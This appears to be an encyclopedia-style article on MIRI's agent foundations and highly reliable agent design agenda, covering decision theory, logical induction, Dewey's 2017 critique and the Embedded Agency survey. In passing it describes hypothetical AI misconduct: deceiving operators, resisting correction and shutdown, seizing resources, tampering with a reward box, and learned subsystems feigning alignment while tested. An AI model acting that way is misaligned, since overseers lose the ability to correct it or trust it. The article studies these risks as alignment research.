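# Agent foundations and highly reliable agent design (HRAD)

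## The 2014 research agenda and the origin of the two names

Agent foundations is theoretical research into how a system that learns about the world and acts in it should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about its successors. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which used it for a program of mathematical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was the largest part of that program. Its aim is a formal account of how an agent can reliably pursue any given goal, and it does not address which goal the agent should have.

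MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, the institute spent several years mostly on public writing, persuasion and conferences, then changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research. It was small and outside mainstream academia, with expenses of $1.65 million in 2015. It was concerned about a machine that surpasses people in general reasoning. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so such a machine would by default have reasons, without any malice, to take resources that people use, deceive its operators and resist correction.

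The name "highly reliable agent design" comes from the heading of the longest section in Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which came out on 23 December. "Agent foundations" was in use by March 2015, when MIRI opened a website for technical discussion of the agenda's problems, announced in *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). MIRI retitled the report *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in July 2016, according to a note added to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It had drawn up a second agenda, on machine learning, and wanted to distinguish the two.

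The text also changed slightly. The original 2014 version said that in safety-critical applications it is crucial "that the theory come first". The later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), said only that "certain theoretical insights" must come first. It also said that the theory would make aligned systems "markedly" easier to design, rather than "drastically" easier.

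### Three parts and four tests

Soares and Fallenstein split the alignment problem into three parts. Highly reliable agent design concerns whether a system will pursue the goal it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Error tolerance concerns the programmers' mistakes. A system should let people correct it or shut it down, although most goals give it a reason to prevent that. Value specification (called "The Value Learning Problem" in the 2014 text) concerns the goal itself. A machine told to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects, and nobody can code everything that "without doing anything bad" means, so the machine has to learn it.

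The 2014 agenda selected problems that met four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, so that researchers could make progress on it immediately. It had to be uncrowded, so the agenda left out program verification, which was considered crucial but already had an active research community. It had to be focused, meaning useful for making systems aligned in particular, not just intelligent. Finally, it had to be unsafe to delegate to machines. An AI system with poor vision can help improve computer vision and has reasons to do so, but a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers should not be asked to design the fix for that incentive.

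The agenda meets the test of focus less clearly than the others. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty strike some people as generic AI theory, and that progress on them might make all kinds of intelligent systems easier to design. They replied that people could probably build a powerful system from poorly understood heuristics, but would be unlikely to be able to align it.

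### Why theory should come before a working system

The central argument starts from the limits of testing. In 2002 the researchers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modeled on natural selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, with no oscillator of its own. Bird and Layzell would never have seen this in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A search process smarter than people would find stranger shortcuts, and a surprise could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers need both tests and a formal understanding, which consists of a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should solve it. Designers can write the problem statement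 before the system exists, but the explanation has to wait until afterward.

The researchers took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by building the tree of every possible continuation and working backward from the final positions. No machine can build the full tree, but practical chess programs approximate this method, and a programmer without the concepts of trees and backtracking would have had little reason to trust a heuristic. Writing for MIRI in July 2015, Soares turned this into a way of finding research problems by asking what nobody could program even with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. Anything that fits this description requires a missing concept, which faster hardware will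 not supply.

The analogy supports the argument, but not enough to establish it. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion more than four decades after Shannon's paper, was a tree-searching program, so Shannon's theory described what engineers built. There is no guarantee that a theory developed in advance will also describe advanced AI. Soares observed that researchers were advancing neural networks without a theory of why they worked, and the agenda concedes that application has often preceded theory. One early commenter in the discussion thread *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful safety theory ahead of the capabilities, and thought that the two must evolve together. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that all work done in advance risks proving irrelevant, and that starting late was worse.

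### Realistic world-models

The section on highly reliable agents sets out four problems, and in each a standard theory leaves something out. For learning, that theory is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method for predicting the next bit in a sequence. It considers every computable hypothesis, discards those that the data contradict, and weights the rest by simplicity. In the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds action and reward. At each turn, it uses the surviving hypotheses, weighted in the same way, to choose the action expected to lead to the most reward. No computer can run either one, but they define the right answer for a wide class of problems.

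Solomonoff's and Hutter's definitions both place the agent outside the world it models, connected to it only by a channel for inputs and outputs. They don't apply to a real machine, which is an embedded agent. It is part of its world, smaller than that world, and can be changed by it. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares described the agent's task as inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent. This requires specifying which universes contain a given algorithm, how the agent should weigh them, and how to score its performance. MIRI called this the problem of naturalized induction, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) later organized its survey of the whole field around the agent's place inside its world.

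AIXI's reward raises a separate problem. Suppose a box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would become very good at answering if the box were unbreakable, but if the box could be broken, the plan with the highest score would probably be to open it and change the score. It would be better to give the machine a goal about the world. Soares's example was to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four others. But AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs that output predicted observations, and no part of them is labeled as a carbon atom. The machine would have to find the atoms inside its own model, and find them again after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares and Fallenstein named this problem ontology identification.

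### Decision theory and the copy

Choosing the best action means working out what would happen after each possible action and taking the one with the highest expected payoff. But a deterministic program takes exactly one action, so considering any other means supposing that a fixed algorithm gives an output that it does not give. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of them.

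The prisoner's dilemma shows why the theory matters. Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In this example, the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program in another room.

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent judges an action by what it causes. The agent's move does not cause the copy's move, so the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, with some probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating then yields 3*p*, and defecting yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1. Defecting yields *p* + 1 more, whatever *p* is. So the agent defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

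Yet the two moves cannot differ. An agent that accounts for this logical link compares only two outcomes, 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The link need not be perfect. If the other player makes the same move 98% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 for cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, made the same argument with other payoffs and a 90% match, and gave the more practical example of an AI system whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict it.

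Many decision theorists reject this conclusion and hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, because the agent gains by defecting whatever the copy does. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 critique of MIRI's later theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz called the theory's advice in the twin case "insane". Part of the disagreement is about whose decision is at issue. Soares and Fallenstein granted that someone who can rewrite the agent after the copying should make it defect, as causal reasoning implies. But a designer of AI systems writes the program before the copying, and so does better with one that cooperates.

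The arithmetic above is also not yet a theory, because the 98% figures come from asking what the agent should expect given that it cooperates. This is the method of evidential decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein rejected as well. In their counterexample, an investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the investor perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. She sends a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. An evidential reasoner who receives the demand pays, since paying is a sign that there is no scandal. Such an investor loses about $100 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that always refuses. A sound theory has to take into account the agent's link to its copy but ignore its correlation with the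 scandal. It also has to define what counts as a copy, including whether the same algorithm in another programming language does.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made some progress in 2014 by showing that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, based on what they prove about each other, without becoming exploitable.

### Logical uncertainty

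To reason about a copy, an agent must reason about what a program will output before running it, which ordinary probability theory does not account for. Soares and Fallenstein described a box with one chute on top, two below, and a complex machine inside that sends a ball to one of the lower chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary sense, but even someone with the complete blueprint may be unable to say where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Probability theory treats the person with the blueprint as already knowing the answer, because it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

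Dropping the assumption means giving probabilities to worlds that are in fact impossible, such as one in which the machine sends the ball the wrong way. A limited reasoner can treat any such world as possible until it finds a contradiction, but it also needs starting probabilities. Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of these in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computation can approximate it. MIRI soon reported its main advance, a method called logical induction, which addressed this problem.

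### Vingean reflection

Instead of designing a superintelligent system directly, people may build a less intelligent one that improves itself or writes its successor. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system can judge the smarter one. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares examined how an initial agent should reason about its future versions. The agent cannot check what its successor would do in each situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about such a successor in general terms, without knowing its actions in advance.

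Formal proof runs into an obstacle here, although it seems the natural tool when the stakes are this high. Suppose that the parent lets its successor act whenever the successor proves that an action is safe. To approve this arrangement, the parent must be able to infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor has proved it. If both use the same formal system, the parent must prove within that system that whatever the system proves is true. Kurt Gödel showed that no sufficiently strong consistent system can prove its own consistency. The logician Martin Löb showed that if such a system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it already proves the statement. A system that proved this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. According to the post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent can thus trust only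 a reasoner with a "strictly weaker" system than its own, so a chain of self-improving machines would have to weaken its logic at every step.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that this problem could be an artifact of the model, since practical machines will not reason by formal proof alone, but answered that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at probabilistic logic. MIRI (2016) reported no major theoretical breakthrough on the problem since late 2012 and made it a lower priority.

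### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

None of the four problems mentions neural networks. This was deliberate, as the 2014 agenda made no assumptions about when advanced AI would arrive or what it would look like. By 2016 the success of deep learning had made it more likely that advanced AI would use similar techniques, and in May MIRI (2016) announced a second program on what follows if techniques like those of the day lead to general AI. In slides for an August talk, MIRI (2016) stated the program's assumptions that future systems might closely resemble current ones and that general AI might arrive within 20 years.

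*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight topics, all under value specification or error tolerance. Three keep people involved: systems that notice when their training data leave a case ambiguous, systems that imitate humans, and systems whose actions an overseer can assess. The other five, for systems that act with more autonomy, are goals defined in terms of the world rather than the system's sensor readings, concepts that exclude odd edge cases, limits on side effects, optimization that stops once a result is good enough, and the removal of incentives to deceive or to seize resources. Taylor and colleagues described highly reliable agent design, now in the singular, as a separate research program that had been a major focus of the older agenda.

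In *New paper* (2016), MIRI said it would spend about half its time on each agenda. It also compared them with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a proposal from researchers at Google and OpenAI that started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems. Agent foundations started instead with the problems people understood least, because MIRI thought those would take the most work and were most likely to change the overall picture.

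MIRI rated its 2015 progress higher on the older work. It reported sizable progress on naturalized induction and logical uncertainty, modest progress on decision theory and Vingean reflection, and only limited progress on error tolerance and value specification, the subjects of the new agenda. That August it listed six researchers for the first three of those problems and five for the machine-learning topics. By June 2017 Jessica Taylor, the second agenda's lead author, had published a post explaining why she was no longer working on it.

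## Daniel Dewey's 2017 critique and the replies to it

In mid-2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy (the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), published *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He explained why he doubted that HRAD would do much to make AI safe, and why he still wanted it to receive some funding. He had been talking with MIRI's researchers for about five years and had helped run a formal review of their work in 2016.

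### The 2016 review

For that review, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results. MIRI sent four papers and one result it had not yet written up, all on HRAD. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, because a larger grant would mostly have paid for new hires. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the papers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda related to safer AI.

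Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It called the judgment about potential "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in a theorem prover. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

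MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' reaction is weak evidence about its progress, but an outside funder also had no obvious way to check that progress. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000.

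### Logical induction

Logical induction was the result that MIRI had not written up. MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, and no outside academic reviewed it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) then presented a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted.

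The method treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the reasoner publishes new prices. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if it would result from some assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with the list so far. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. "Efficiently computable" means roughly that the time needed to compute the trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

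This weakens an older standard, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. No limited reasoner can meet it, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner does can always win.

The criterion is simple, but a great deal follows from it:

- Prices must settle down. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high.
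- Prices must reflect statistical patterns. If no fast method predicts distant digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. At 5 cents, a trader could buy share after share, of which about one in ten would pay $1, for an average gain of 5 cents.
- Prices must run ahead of proof. If a fast program lists statements that are all provable, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches $1, even if its proof would take far longer to find.
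- The price of a statement cannot sink to zero unless the statement is refutable. Otherwise a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares, any of which might still pay.

A reasoner that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, also learns its own probabilities and comes to trust its later beliefs over its present ones, which is relevant to the problem of Vingean reflection. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed.

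Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, caps each one's losses, and combines them into one giant trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day *n* the algorithm searches for prices at which the giant trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out. The giant trader's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so the giant trader cannot exploit the prices. If any single trader could exploit them, the giant trader could too, so no trader can.

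This algorithm's search is far too slow for practical use. There is also no computable formula for how long it takes the price of a provable statement to come close to $1. If there were, a computer could decide whether any given statement is provable by waiting that long and checking the price, which is impossible in general. The algorithm also can't choose which questions to spend its time on. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compared it to Solomonoff induction, whose basic approach of rewarding accurate predictors and penalizing complexity is now common in machine learning. They hoped that logical induction would likewise lead to methods people could use.

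### MIRI's case as Dewey understood it

Dewey defined HRAD as work that aims to describe the basics of reasoning and decision-making in a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". Ideally, solutions to the agenda's four problems would together fully describe an agent pursuing a goal in the world, leaving efficiency aside. This description would resemble a corrected AIXI, and there would be rigorous reasons why no other description is satisfying.

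Dewey found MIRI's argument for HRAD hard to pin down. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write out detailed versions, but these didn't persuade them or seem to capture MIRI's views. He settled on a simple version he had worded with Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director. In this version, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned. They therefore need to understand what they are doing, starting with that account. On this reading, HRAD is a kind of basic science, like the work of Maxwell or Turing, and it protects mainly against problems nobody has foreseen.

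Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. He also agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced system that comes without a description that makes them confident it is aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would produce such a description.

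Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments on Dewey's post. He called the summary decent but revised the claim about minor mistakes, saying he meant choices that look small early in a design and later make the system extremely hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That decision was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not think the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" before anyone ran it. He expected a seriously flawed design usually to fail, or to be misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He worried that they would be unable to fix the problem in a reasonable amount of time.

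Soares also put less weight on unforeseen problems. He wrote that MIRI had particular failures in mind, such as a system whose goal matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges as it grows stronger, or a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers. When Dewey asked which HRAD topic addressed which failure, Soares answered that there was usually no simple pairing. He said that understanding logical uncertainty or counterfactuals would help with many failures by making the whole system easier to understand. This is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it gives outsiders little to check, because no particular failure would go away if the research succeeded.

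### Dewey's four credences

Dewey expressed his doubts as credences and marked two of them with question marks. He expected parts of his critique to be wrong, because colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will produce descriptions that apply usefully to advanced AI systems | 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research | 20% |
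| Other research, especially on learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD | 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, allowing for the other research | 10% |

Dewey treated the 10% as the figure that matters for decisions but did not show how he reached it. If the 75% were the chance that other research makes HRAD unnecessary, and the two questions were independent, the result would be 20% × 25% = 5%. His higher figure may be partly due to his respect for MIRI's researchers. He wrote that their optimism significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to assign.

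### Whether the theory would fit real systems

To judge whether HRAD would apply to AI systems, Dewey looked for cases in which a complete axiomatic description, a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or avoid a problem in an AI system. He found none. The closest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, and neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. However, two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration.

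Dewey saw two further obstacles. First, engineers would have to approximate the ideal theory, and the approximation might be impractical or might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Logical induction's guarantees, for example, concern the long run, so anyone who replaced the algorithm with a fast one would have to show separately that the guarantees still held. Second, the theory's concepts might be the wrong ones. A neural network that predicts its next input could perhaps be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might explain nothing about how the network works or fails. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017.

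Soares agreed that complete axiomatic descriptions had no such record. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field already used, such as penalizing complexity and searching a tree of possible moves. He hoped for theory more like the work of Thomas Bayes, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, or Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. Bayesian reasoning helps machine learning researchers see why a method should work, and Soares expected a good model of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, compared HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements for software that runs several processes at once, such as that any process waiting for a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic covers only one aspect of a program, but it makes that aspect much easier to get right.

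These replies describe a less complete theory than Dewey's definition did, and a partial theory of this kind is more likely to be achievable. The work of Bayes and Shannon shows that basic theory can be enormously useful in computing, but these examples were picked after their success, so they don't show how often a theory developed in advance turns out to be that useful. Dewey thought researchers could test HRAD more directly by checking whether it helps explain how programs like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, fail. AlphaGo faces logical uncertainty because it has to estimate the result of a calculation over future moves that is too large to carry out.

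### Few backers among AI researchers

Dewey would have expected a promising basic science of AI to win more strong supporters among AI researchers than HRAD had. He thought MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained only part of their indifference. The reviewers in 2016 had described the papers accurately, and a few had been impressed, which he would not expect from people who had dismissed the work out of hand. MIRI had also promoted other topics that did catch on. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had made value alignment a central theme of his work, and researchers at his center were publishing on value specification and on systems that accept correction.

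Dewey himself raised MIRI's decision theory as an awkward case. He was "pretty sure" it was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He trusted the handful who had studied the work closely and attributed the others' silence to social factors. He saw no comparable group of AI researchers vouching for HRAD. Still, decision theory is one of HRAD's four problems, so he had granted that academics could undervalue part of the program.

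Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose ideas had influenced MIRI's decision theory, questioned the funder's choice of advisors. All four either had a background in machine learning or favored an approach to alignment based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at the AI lab OpenAI, which had received a grant from the same funder, and Dai saw no sign that anyone sympathetic to HRAD had advised on that grant. Another commenter answered that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and moved toward machine learning over time. Dai named several others who knew it well, including Stuart Armstrong and Vadim Kosoy.

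Dai's objection is somewhat persuasive, since researchers with the same training may have the same blind spots. But it doesn't fit Christiano well. According to Open Philanthropy, he tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work, even though he had a competing approach.

### Learning to reason from humans

That competing approach was the main reason for Dewey's 75%. Machine learning systems of the time usually learned to make decisions in whatever way scored well on their training task. Under "learning to reason from humans", developers would instead train a system directly on the steps of reasoning, so that each step matched a human demonstration or won human approval. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of steps that people endorsed. It would also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people rely on when they aren't sure which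 theory of knowledge or decision is right. Dewey also wanted such systems to be conservative, noticing unfamiliar situations and checking with people before acting.

The system would not need a perfect model of human judgment. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that even a vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they would not approve of being killed. On this view, a system that roughly understands what people want will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which will improve its understanding. Dewey added that if the lack of a deeper theory mattered, some of the resulting failures would probably appear early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and researchers could then return to the theory. He acknowledged that some failures would not appear early, such as a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to. He also thought that learned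 rules of reasoning might be harder to keep aligned in systems much more capable than people, and that parts of HRAD, possibly logical uncertainty, could prove necessary.

Dai replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on the alternative. Dai also saw a specific weakness in Christiano's approach, which was that a system whose human overseers reject powerful but dangerous techniques has to compete with systems whose owners allow those techniques. He also noted that Christiano had added notes to one of his posts from March 2016, saying it was "not at all clear" that one ingredient, robust learning, was possible.

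Christiano agreed that his approach had received less scrutiny. But he was already writing code for it, he said, which made it easier to criticize than MIRI's. He also argued that most of its known problems would recur in MIRI's program:

- Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can go wrong in ways analogous to the failures of trained neural networks, so MIRI would have to solve the same reliability problem.
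- His own plan built a stronger system by splitting hard tasks into steps small enough for a person to do. MIRI would have to split thought into steps simple enough to program explicitly, which he considered harder.
- Critics had attacked his definitions of what people would want after long reflection. He thought that MIRI's equivalent had escaped the same attacks mainly by being vague.

Dai disputed the comparison between MIRI's and Christiano's ways of splitting up thought. MIRI wanted to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power, while Christiano wanted to organize many copies of a short-lived human. A solution for an agent with a well-defined goal might not help people who cannot state their goals. If Christiano was right about the overlap, however, the overlap does little to support HRAD because, as he pointed out, shared problems are a reason to work on those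 problems rather than on decision theory or logical uncertainty. Dai's argument about scrutiny is a good reason to be less confident in the 75% figure. Dewey answered that the case for Christiano's approach still seemed more solid to him, even with only one person making it.

One commenter thought that a rapid jump in AI capability would favor HRAD because designers might have only one chance to get the fundamentals right, while gradual progress would give them warnings and time to experiment. Dewey was not convinced even in the rapid case, because he worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would add risk. He preferred systems that people could correct.

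### Why Dewey favored some funding, and the grant that followed

Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work" because he saw a 10% chance that it would help significantly with such a serious problem. Few other researchers or funders were likely to take it up, so a grant could make a real difference if the work proved valuable. MIRI could also expand with money alone, while most AI safety projects needed a lot of the funder's staff time too. However, he expected most of the value of current grants to come from drawing more capable people into the field, and HRAD attracted few AI researchers. He thought MIRI was about the right size to preserve the idea and keep testing it, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

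A comment on the LessWrong copy of Dewey's post, *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, quoted a related argument from an August 2017 blog post. The argument was that a research program can be worth supporting because it rests on assumptions that no other group is exploring, even if they are controversial.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy went further than Dewey had in supporting MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described this as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. The grant's $1.25 million a year was close to the sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

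Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for its large grant to MIRI. It had made more grants in AI safety since 2016, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like an outsized endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. This single review of one result partly answers the complaint that HRAD had no serious backers, but it does not show that the theory would apply to real systems or that it was more promising than learning from humans. On balance, the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it wrote that there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial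 chance of proving extremely valuable.

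## 2018 to 2022: the case is restated and the label widens

Dewey had judged HRAD as an attempt to describe an ideal reasoner completely. From 2018 MIRI stated a looser aim, which it called deconfusion. Deconfusing a concept means making it clear enough to reason about, whether or not this leads to an agent design. MIRI explained the idea in a November update, which staff member Rob Bensinger shared on the forum LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018).

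*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Issa Rice and David Manheim, 2022) collects statements of MIRI's aim. Its researchers hoped to find a coherent way to think about agency, counterfactuals and logical uncertainty, as others eventually had for infinity, electromagnetism and the origin of animals, which had all once thoroughly confused people. They compared aligning an AI system without that understanding to building a moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus. Abram Demski of MIRI wrote in 2018 that he did not believe in "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on the subject because he was still confused about it, and because safety research seemed fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted.

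Deconfusion is easier to achieve than the complete description Dewey had in mind, but harder to test, because researchers mostly have to judge for themselves whether they are less confused. A later post, *We are confused about agency*, says the word "confused" does not quite fit, because it suggests that people lack even the concepts to begin discussing agency.

### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys these confusions through two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pixels and choose the presses that lead to the best result, without having to think about himself. Emmy is playing real life. She is part of her world, so she cannot hold all of it in her head, and her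 choices are themselves facts about it. She can also change herself, and her parts may work against each other.

AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy equally well, and they divided what was missing into four areas, which they saw as different views of one problem.

| Area | Question | Place in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How can an agent compare actions when it will in fact take only one of them? | Decision theory |
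| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world bigger than itself? | Realistic world-models and logical uncertainty |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent build a smarter successor that still serves its goals? | Vingean reflection, plus value learning and correction, which stood outside HRAD |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent keep its own parts from working against it? | None |

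Robust delegation combined subjects that the 2014 agenda had treated separately. It covers both the first agent's problem of trusting its successor and the successor's problem of learning the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology".

Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem shows how ordinary reasoning can lead an agent that knows its own source code to make a plainly bad choice. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It spends a long time searching for proofs. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The problem comes from the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the agent found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be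 true, because the agent would not take the $10, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behavior often doesn't help. An agent that almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, will expect turning right to end badly, because a damaged machine does other foolish things too. That expectation may be its only reason for turning left. The five-and-ten agent shows how much can go wrong without a theory of logical counterfactuals, but it isn't a guide to how practical programs will fail, because they don't choose by searching for proofs about themselves.

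Subsystem alignment was the new area. An agent whose goal is to save the world may delegate making money to a subsystem whose only goal is money, and that subsystem may propose plans that make money by wrecking the world. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, because any powerful search through a large enough space of programs may find one that pursues a goal of its own. That program has a reason to look aligned while the search is testing it. Demski and Garrabrant added that people know how to get strong optimization only by finding things they don't understand and checking whether they work. That is also a fair description of training a neural network, so subsystem alignment was the part of the survey closest to the AI systems people were building.

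### Four arguments for HRAD

None of this settled how the research would make AI safer, and its supporters gave different answers. In 2020, Rice wrote a forum post to work out what the two sides disagreed about. Rice and Manheim developed the post into their paper, which separates four arguments.

The most modest argument for HRAD is incidental utility, which holds that the research teaches people something useful about safety. Wei Dai, for example, thought decision theory could reveal failures caused by flawed decision procedures. The argument rests on few assumptions, but it gives no reason to prefer HRAD to other work. It fails only if the research does net harm, for instance by speeding up AI capabilities more than safety. Dai gave that possibility as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

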